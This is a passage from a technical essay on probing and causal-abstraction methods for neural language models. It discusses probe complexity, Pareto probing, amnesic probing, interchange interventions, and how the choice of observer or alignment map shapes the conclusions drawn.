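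| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| 2, 1, 3, 4 | 0.811 | 0 | 0.811 |

The first observer does better with the second code because the verb is at one end. The second observer learns nothing from that code, since all four numbers fall into one bin.

If two injective networks have no output vector in common, then for any family of predictors that ranks one network higher, another family ranks it lower. Let $\sigma$ be the function that turns each network's vector for a sentence into the other network's vector for the same sentence. If every predictor in the original family applies $\sigma$ to its input first, the new family extracts from each network exactly what the original family extracted from the other.

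This proves less than it seems to, because $\sigma$ usually has to recover the sentence from one network's vectors and then run the other network on it. Nobody would choose such a complicated observer. But ordinary observers can also rank representations differently. For example, Whitney and colleagues' ranking of ELMo's layers by code length changed as the number of labelled words grew.

Pimentel and Cotterell complain that restricting probes to linear ones or to a subset of neurons seems arbitrary. But their own agent has a Gaussian prior over its weights with a standard deviation of 10, and nothing about language requires that value. They also quote two cognitive scientists, Gallistel and King, who found the subjectivity of information "deeply unsettling" when it is computed from an observer's beliefs alone. Averaging over the true distribution partly answers this worry, because it makes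 the amount of information a specified observer gets an objective fact, but we still have to choose the observer.

A useful observer needs limits, and someone has to justify them. If we try to avoid that choice by merging the two families in the table, both codes yield 0.811 bits, which removes the disagreement but also the ranking. Enlarging the family further only brings V-information closer to mutual information.

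### Reporting the whole trade-off

An experimenter can report results for many levels of probe complexity instead of choosing one. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that both extremes of complexity give degenerate answers. Results from the most accurate probes reflect the sentence rather than the representation, as the original argument showed. The simplest probes do best on one-hot codes, which give each word type its own coordinate, because a very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity.

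They call a probe *Pareto optimal* if no other probe in the family is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes form a curve of accuracy against complexity, and the area under this curve, the *Pareto hypervolume*, summarises it in one number. To draw the curve, one needs a measure of complexity, and they tried several:

- the *rank* of a linear probe's matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the vectors that the probe uses;
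- the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which also depends on how large the weights are;
- a probe's accuracy on its own training data after the experimenters have shuffled the labels, which measures how well it can memorise.

For each language, task and representation, they trained 50 linear probes with a penalty on the nuclear norm, 50 with a limit on the rank, and 50 MLPs with up to five layers for the memorisation measure. The table gives the hypervolumes for parts of speech in pairs, BERT first and fastText second.

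| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.78, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.70 |
| English | 0.91, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86, 0.90 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.57 |
| Turkish | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.75, 0.76 | 0.67, 0.69 |

BERT does best in English and fastText does best in Turkish on all three measures. In Basque, Finnish and Marathi, which does best depends on the complexity measure. Some of these differences are small, but in Finnish fastText leads by 0.04 on one measure and trails by 0.02 on another.

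Another problem with the nuclear norm is that, unlike rank, it depends on the scale of the vectors. If we multiply all the vectors by 10, a probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, so its nuclear norm falls to a tenth although nothing relevant about the representation has changed.

The hypervolume also depends on the scale of the complexity axis. Suppose probes on one representation reach 90% accuracy at every complexity from 1 to 100, and probes on another reach 70% up to a complexity of 10 and 95% above it. The second curve's average height is about 93% on a linear axis, which puts the second representation ahead, but only 82.5% on a logarithmic axis, which puts it behind. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curve. The curves are enough to rank the representations if one is ahead at every complexity, but if the curves cross,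 the reader still has to decide which part of the axis matters.

On part-of-speech tagging, simple MLP probes were about as accurate as complex ones. The task may be too easy, since a table that gives each word its most common tag is right 86% of the time in English. Pimentel and colleagues therefore proposed full dependency parsing, in which the probe has to find the grammatical head of every word in the sentence. With the memorisation measure, BERT's hypervolume for English was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText was slightly ahead in Marathi, at 0.27 to 0.25. The results still depended on the observer, since one-hot codes again did best when the nuclear norm was severely limited.

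Pimentel and Cotterell later disputed the need for harder tasks. Even part-of-speech tagging is hard with only a few labelled words, and they found different learning curves for different representations.

### Letting the data choose the probe

Bayesian statisticians compare models by their *evidence*, the probability that a model gave to the observed data before seeing any of it. For a probe with prior $\pi$ over its parameters $\phi$, the evidence is

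$$p(t_1,\dots,t_N\mid r_1,\dots,r_N) = \int \pi(\phi)\prod_{n=1}^{N} q(t_n\mid r_n,\phi)\,d\phi.$$

A probe that is too simple gets low evidence because none of its settings fits the tags. A probe that is too flexible also gets low evidence, because its prior spreads probability over many labellings, most of which did not occur. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) uses evidence to compare representations, scoring each by the highest value that any probe in a chosen set attains. This score measures the representation's *inductive bias* for the task, meaning how strongly it favours the right predictions before the probe has seen any labels.

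The toy language shows how the selection works. A single split can express eight rules: six from the three split positions, each with two ways to label the sides, and two that always give the same answer. One candidate prior gives these eight rules equal probability, and the other gives equal probability to all 16 ways of labelling four codes. Once every sentence has occurred, each prior's evidence is the share of its rules that fit the data.

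With the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4, no single split isolates the verb, so the split prior has zero evidence and the full table has 1/16. With 2, 1, 3 and 4, one split rule fits, and the split prior's evidence rises to 1/8. The full table therefore has the highest evidence for the first code and the split prior has the highest for the second, where the evidence is one bit better.

But the experimenter still has to choose the candidate priors. They could add one that puts all its weight on the correct rule for the first code and another that does the same for the second, and both codes would then have an evidence of 1. So taking the maximum over every possible prior would make all injective representations equal again whenever the sentence determines the tag. *Pareto Probing* had already warned that one can "hack" the prior to favour certain probes.

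In practice, the maximum is taken over a limited class, such as linear probes. Using this method, *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* found that fastText offers a better inductive bias than BERT in some situations. This agrees with several of the earlier comparisons, which used different observers.

Rankings by Bayesian evidence still depend on sample size. By the chain rule, the negative log evidence is the online code length of a learner that updates after every tag, so these rankings can also reverse as the dataset grows. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) raises the separate limitation that a single number for the amount of inductive bias can't be used to test competing explanations of how the bias arises.

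### Copying the part that reads the vector

The observer's limits can also come from the network itself. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have the same architecture as the component that reads the vectors. The probe then measures how much information this component *could* extract. In terms of V-information, the family $\mathcal V$ contains every function the component could compute with some setting of its weights.

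This is a reason to use linear probes at the last layer of a language model, because the model multiplies that layer's vectors by a matrix and converts the result to probabilities. It doesn't apply in the middle of the network, where other components process the vectors.

In a transformer, only attention combines information from several positions, so Pimentel and colleagues built a probe that works like a single attention head. For words $i$ and $j$, the head computes a score from two matrices, $K$ and $Q$, and converts the scores into weights:

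$$\alpha_{ij} = (K r_i)^\top Q r_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{\alpha_{ij'}}}.$$

The property $T$ is the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to its grammatical head. To get a probability for a tree $t$, they multiply the weights of all its links and divide by the same product summed over every possible tree:

$$q(t\mid r) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\in t} w_{ij}}{\sum_{t'}\prod_{(i,j)\in t'} w_{ij}}.$$

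There are far too many trees to add up one by one, but a theorem from graph theory turns the sum into a determinant. Training starts from random $K$ and $Q$ and leaves the language model unchanged.

English sentences have an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their syntax trees on average. The attention probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer, 27.7 from ALBERT's and 25.5 from RoBERTa's, which is 82% to 90% of the total. The 31.2-bit estimate comes from a larger neural probe, and if that probe missed some information, these percentages are too high. The attention probe extracted much less from an untrained network of the same design, so this measure can distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, which mutual information cannot do.

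Small changes to the probe affected the results. Forcing $K$ and $Q$ to be equal, as in an earlier type of probe for syntax, made the score $\alpha_{ij}$ the same in both directions and lowered the best English result to 23 bits. Anyone using that probe would have underestimated the information available to a head by 5 bits.

This seems the best-motivated choice for questions about the network, but it still leaves some decisions to the experimenter. Each layer adds its output to the vectors and passes the sum on, so many later components can read traces of the same vector. If we count all the remaining layers as one component, we get the larger probe that Choi and colleagues trained on a speech model, which recovered information that a linear probe missed. A real attention head also doesn't output a probability for each tree, so the experimenters added that step.

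More importantly, the result is only an upper bound on what the head actually extracts. When Pimentel and colleagues put the weights of BERT's own attention heads into the formula, none produced anything that strongly resembled a syntax tree. The information may be spread over several heads, or the network may not use it in this form.

### A user with a budget

People who want to build something from the vectors have limited data and computation, so it helps them to know that the ranking of representations can reverse as labelled data grows. For grammatical relations in English, Pimentel and Cotterell's learning curves favour fastText for someone with very few labelled examples and ALBERT for someone with the whole treebank.

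An observer's resources also include knowledge. Suppose two people receive the same whole-layer state from GPT-2. One has the model's weights and can recover the text with SIPIT, the algorithm that tests candidate tokens until the computed vectors match the ones she received. She can then run the best available tagger on the text. It hardly matters to her whether the network has been trained or which layer the vectors come from, though the layer may affect the running time.

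The other person has only vectors and their tags, and doesn't know what text or network produced the vectors. He has to learn how vectors relate to tags from these examples, so the way a layer arranges its vectors matters a lot to him. The difference between the two people is knowledge of the function that produced the vectors, which Nottingham said the data-processing argument leaves out.

The first observer is the right one to assume when deciding whether stored vectors might expose private text, because the weights of many models are public. The second is better for choosing a layer for a tagger that will be trained on few labeled examples. Neither is a good model of the network itself, which does not reconstruct its input by trial and error and is not trained on linguists' tags.

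No ranking of representations holds for every observer, as the objection holds, but that doesn't make every choice of observer arbitrary. A question about a particular user or component partly limits which observer to choose. The objection is much stronger against the claim that one representation "encodes more syntax" than another, because that claim doesn't specify an observer.

### Does ease of extraction predict behaviour?

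Ease of extraction would matter beyond probing if it also predicted what a network does. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this for fine-tuning in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They asked which of two features a model comes to rely on when both predict the label in most of its training data.

The *target* feature always gives the right label, while the *spurious* feature tends to occur with the target feature. If a model has to learn which sentences are grammatical, for example, the target feature could be whether the subject agrees with the verb, and the spurious one whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. With "wounds", the sentence has only the spurious feature and is ungrammatical. The more such counterexamples the training data contain, the stronger the evidence against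 the spurious feature.

Mutual information can't predict the outcome here, because an injective network preserves all the input's information about both features. Lovering and colleagues instead measured each feature's online code length and divided the spurious feature's length by the target's. A high ratio means the target is easy to extract relative to the spurious feature.

They began with small recurrent networks, trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2, with a code length of roughly 400 bits. When the target was the presence of the number 1, its code length was about 290 bits, and the network learned the right rule with just 0.1% counterexamples. When the target was whether the first and last numbers were equal, the code length was about 398,000 bits, and the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples.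 (That is worse than guessing, which would cost one bit per label. The classifiers trained on the early blocks had overfitted and were confidently wrong.)

The main experiments used 20 pairs of features in English sentences generated from templates, with an initial training set of 2,000 sentences. The measure for each pair was the smallest share of counterexamples with which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect. This share was generally lower when the target feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious one. The rank correlation between the share and the ratio of the target's extractability to the spurious feature's was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. In most cases the ratio was a better predictor than the extractability of either feature alone.

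This is good evidence that ease of extraction can predict more than probe scores, but the observer is unusual. Lovering and colleagues measured code lengths by fine-tuning the whole model on one feature at a time, instead of training a probe on a frozen network. This observer suits the question because it is nearly the same learner whose behaviour they wanted to predict, but the correlations don't show that a linear probe on frozen vectors would predict it equally well. Lovering and colleagues also note that they haven't shown the relation to be causal. Their 2021 experiments tested fine-tuning, while people now often direct much larger models through prompts alone.

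Extractability *before* fine-tuning predicts which features a model adopts. After fine-tuning, extractability can be misleading about what the model relies on. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models tend to predict that it does when the second sentence repeats words from the first. Mendelson and Belinkov found that training methods that discourage this shortcut can make word overlap easier to extract from the model's vectors, although one might expect them to make it harder.

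Training against the shortcut made overlap easier to detect, not harder. Mendelson and Belinkov trained linear probes to detect overlap and measured *compression*, the length of a code that treats both labels as equally likely, divided by the online code length. Compression was 1.9 for the pre-trained model, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and as high as 4.9 after training against the shortcut. The model with a compression of 4.9 was correct on 74.0% of pairs where overlap suggests the wrong answer, compared with 38.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. A model may have to detect overlap in order to correct for it.

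The pattern seems to depend on the feature and the training method. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that affect the right answer but don't determine it alone, such as word overlap, from irrelevant ones, such as added exclamation marks. In its synthetic data, the relevant features stayed easy to extract however weakly they correlated with the label, while the irrelevant ones became harder to extract as the correlation weakened. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) again found that most methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts made the shortcuts easier to extract, but its own method made several of them harder.

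## Does testing what the network uses avoid the problem?

A property can be easy to extract from a network's vectors without affecting the network's output. In Nikolaou and colleagues' "quick brown fox" experiment, for example, the final vectors still distinguished the passages even though the next word was always "dog". One reply to the data-processing argument is therefore to ask what the network *uses* rather than what its vectors contain. On this view, BERT uses parts of speech if changing the part of speech in its vectors would change its output. Researchers test this by removing the property from the vectors, or swapping in its value from another sentence, and letting the network finish its computation.

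### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's vectors just before the layer that predicts words. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property, then projected the vectors so that this classifier could no longer tell them apart. With a single direction $w$ of length 1, the projection is

$$r' = r - (w\cdot r)\,w.$$

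They then trained a new classifier on the projected vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a classifier did at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

In the main experiment, BERT was given the word at each position and only had to reproduce it, which it did 94% of the time. The table shows how often it still did so after the removal, and after the same number of random directions were removed instead.

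| Property | Linear probe's accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
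| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase far more accurately than guessing would (59%), yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was between -0.1 and 0.1. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the phrase-start result alone shows that a high probe score doesn't imply that the network uses the information at this point.

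The positive findings are less secure. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for word prediction, but their method removed 738 of the vectors' 768 dimensions, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. When they gave the correct label back to the model and retrained its last step, word accuracy recovered for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had also destroyed other information.

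The results also changed when BERT had to predict hidden words, as it does in training. Removing information about phrase boundaries then lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. For grammatical relations, the procedure nominally removed 820 directions from 768-dimensional vectors, and accuracy fell to 4.7% whether the directions were chosen or random. By the paper's criterion, this result is not evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

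### What complete removal would destroy

The procedure removes only what linear classifiers can find. To remove *all* mutual information, knowing the cleaned vector must not change the probabilities of the tags. In the four-sentence language, which has three nouns and one verb, this requires giving all four sentences the same code, because any smaller group sharing a code would have a different proportion of verbs. Erasing the 0.811 bits about the tag therefore also erases all 2 bits about the sentence. In a larger language, some information about the sentence can survive, but if the sentence determines the tag, a cleaned vector can never identify its sentence.

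Complete removal would also make the result of the BERT experiment predictable. If the cleaned vector has no information about the part of speech, neither does the word that BERT predicts from it. If every word had only one possible tag, a correct prediction would always have the correct tag. But a prediction that is independent of the tag can match it at most as often as the most common tag occurs, which is 31.8% of the time with the 12 tags. Word accuracy would therefore have to fall from 94% to below 32%, even if BERT only copied the word and never used its part of speech.

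Real words can have several tags. Giving each English word its most common tag is right about 86% of the time, so up to 14 points of accuracy could come from words with a less common tag, which raises the limit to roughly 46%. The measured accuracy after removal was 61.9%, so the cleaned vectors must still have contained information about parts of speech. One could extract it by having BERT predict the word and looking up that word's usual tag.

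Removal therefore has to be defined relative to a class of predictors, just as V-information is. Linear predictors are easiest to justify when the component that reads the vectors is also linear. If the vectors come from earlier in the network, later layers may use information that a linear classifier misses. Suppose two coordinates are each 1 or −1, and a word is a verb if they are equal. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear probe reaches its lowest cross-entropy by ignoring both coordinates and giving each label a probability of 1/2. A nonlinear layer can still compare the coordinates. The linear procedure would remove nothing, so the network's output wouldn't change, which would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use whether a word is a verb.

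### Swapping in a value from another sentence

Swapping doesn't require erasing anything, and it can test a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. "The key next to the counter" should continue with "is", and "The keys next to the counter" with "are". An algorithm for this might first compute a variable $v$, which records whether the subject is singular or plural, and then choose the verb to match $v$. If we run the algorithm on the sentence with "key" (the *base*) but replace $v$ with its value from the sentence with "keys" (the *source*), it outputs "are".

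If a network works like this algorithm, some part of its vector should play the same role as $v$. Copying that part from the source run into the base run should then also produce "are". *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a faster way to locate such parts, requires this before saying that the network realises the variable.

The relevant part need not be one coordinate of the vector. An *alignment map* $\phi$ is a reversible function that rewrites the vector in new coordinates. The experimenter replaces one or more of these with the source's values, converts the result back and lets the network continue. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source vectors, and the first new coordinate stands for $v$, the network continues from

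$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(h_s)_1,\;\phi(h_b)_2,\;\dots,\;\phi(h_b)_d\big).$$

The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains $\phi$ to maximize this accuracy, usually with $\phi$ restricted to rotations. If the outputs always match, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

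### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if $\phi$ can be any reversible function. (Pimentel, the first author of the 2020 paper, supervised the work.) Any algorithm that solves a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
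- Every layer keeps all inputs distinct.
- At every layer, each possible output has some vector that makes the network produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The main idea of the proof works with two sentences and two coordinates. Let $\phi$ send the vector for "key" to (1, 1) and the vector for "keys" to (2, 2), so that each coordinate identifies the sentence. Swapping the first coordinate of "keys" into "key" gives (2, 1). This pair never occurs without a swap, so we can choose freely which vector $\phi^{-1}$ assigns to it. From this pair we can tell that the source was "keys" and the base "key", for which the algorithm outputs "are", so we choose a vector from which the network also outputs "are". For the opposite swap, which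 gives (1, 2), we choose a vector from which the network outputs "is". Every swap then gives the same output as the algorithm.

The same construction can support a conflicting hypothesis. Suppose another algorithm also computes $v$ but ignores it and chooses the verb directly from the sentence. After the swap, this algorithm still outputs "is", so we assign (2, 1) to a vector from which the network outputs "is". For the same network, the variable therefore seems to control the verb under one map and to have no effect under the other.

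If there are infinitely many texts, $\phi$ has to give each text a different value in every coordinate. Such a $\phi$ exists because there are countably many texts and uncountably many real numbers. This counting argument was incomplete when the 2020 paper used it to argue that vectors are unique, but it is sound here because the experimenter is free to choose $\phi$.

The construction requires injectivity. If "key" and "keys" had the same vector, every map would give them the same coordinates, and swapping would change nothing. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers almost surely keep their inputs distinct when their weights are first drawn at random, and Nikolaou and colleagues later proved that this also holds through training for left-to-right models.

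### The same argument in two settings

The two arguments correspond closely.

| Step | Probing | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter may choose | Any function from vectors to tags | Any reversible map of the vectors |
| What injectivity provides | The vector determines the sentence | The new coordinates determine the base and the source |
| What the chosen function does | Predicts the tag from the sentence | Runs the algorithm and selects a vector that gives its output |
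| Result known in advance | $I(T;R)=I(T;S)$ | Every swap gives the algorithm's output |
| Remedy | Restrict the predictors | Restrict the maps |

The theorem about causal abstraction also requires that the network is large enough, solves the task, and can produce every output from every layer. The last condition is needed because an alignment map must produce its answer through the network's remaining layers, whereas a probe can output a tag directly. None of these extra conditions concerns how the network solves the task. Intervening therefore doesn't avoid the original difficulty, since the choice of alignment map replaces the choice of probe.

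The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but finding one from examples could still be hard. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's variable recorded whether the two names appeared in the same order both times or in reverse order the second time. They used a reversible neural network of up to eight layers for $\phi$ and intervened in the middle layer of Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

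The maps reached nearly perfect accuracy on models with random weights, at every size. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do the task. The construction suggests that the maps still worked because swapping between different sentences creates a new combination of coordinates, which the map can send to a vector that produces the right output even if the network's normal output is wrong.

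The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training. The accuracy of rotations roughly followed the model's own and became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained.

A second experiment used small networks that judged whether the vectors were equal in both of two pairs or in neither. The variables for the two equalities seemed hard to find in the third layer with rotations but could be found in every layer with nonlinear maps, so their apparent location depended on the map. Nonlinear maps reached over 80% even on untrained versions of these networks. But for an algorithm whose variable was a copy of the first input vector, they stayed near 50%, probably because they were too small, even though the theorem implies that a suitable map exists.

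### What each restriction assumes

The obvious remedy is to allow only rotations, which assumes that networks store each property in its own linear subspace. Swapping individual neurons makes the stronger assumption that each property has its own neurons. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against simple linear encodings, including a model that arranges the days of the week in a circle. They intuitively trust rotations, whose results track the network's own performance, more than nonlinear maps, but say they can't justify this formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that the right restriction may depend on the kind of system and the task.

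Comparing the result with an untrained network would reveal the problem with the eight-layer maps. The comparison is similar to a baseline for a probe, and assumes that whatever a map achieves on random weights is due to the map. But if the untrained network already scores 100%, the comparison can't show what training added, so one still needs a weaker map.

Testing on new inputs seems more promising, because we wouldn't expect a map that works as a lookup table to work on sentences outside the table. The learned maps for the name task failed when the training and test sentences contained different names, although they had worked on an ordinary test set with familiar names. This test assumes that the network encodes a property in the same way across the new and old inputs, and the experimenter must decide which inputs count as new. The result also depends, again, on how much data the observer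 has, since a map that fails on new names after 1,000 examples might succeed after a million. As a LessWrong post on causal theories of mechanistic interpretability points out, success on any set of inputs can't guarantee success on a larger one, because another network could behave identically on the first set and differently elsewhere.

One can also restrict the algorithms. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a response to the theorem, proposes taking them from linguistic theory, such as rules of phonology and syntax. This assumes that networks process language in roughly the way linguists describe. The restriction would rule out many strange hypotheses, but an unrestricted map could still fit a sensible linguistic rule to a network that doesn't follow it.

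### When linear maps mislead

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can mislead too. Its main example is a rule that no competent English model should follow, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

Suppose a network has a coordinate $x$ that is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and no later layer reads it. Another coordinate, $y$, determines the verb, which is plural when $y$ is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $y$ is −1 for both. Now use the reversible linear map

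$$\phi(x,y) = (x,\;y-x).$$

"Man" becomes (−1, 0) and "woman" becomes (1, −2). Replacing the first coordinate of "man" with that of "woman" gives (1, 0), which converts back to $x=1$ and $y=1$. The network now outputs a plural verb, so gender seems to control the verb, but the link between them comes from the map.

Such maps exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another can steer the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, rotations alone had only a limited effect on the gender rule, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates made gender change the verb much more strongly. The effect appeared on held-out sentences, so an ordinary test of generalisation would not have revealed the problem.

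The second example is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and it might do so with a variable that records whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing the variable's value in "27 and 64" with its value from "18 and 11", which needs no carrying, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations don't produce this result reliably, but the slightly larger class of maps does.

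Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions that this map found, to check whether the model needs them. Accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. The swap could change the answer, but the model could add almost as well without those dimensions. This is strong evidence that the map had not found the model's carrying mechanism, though other parts of a network can sometimes compensate for a missing one.

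They also moved prompts to different points in the two-dimensional space and recorded how the output changed. For real agreement between subject and verb, prompts with singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For carrying, prompts with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. The vectors the model normally produces varied in a direction that had little effect on the answer, and the map connected that direction to one that changed the answer.
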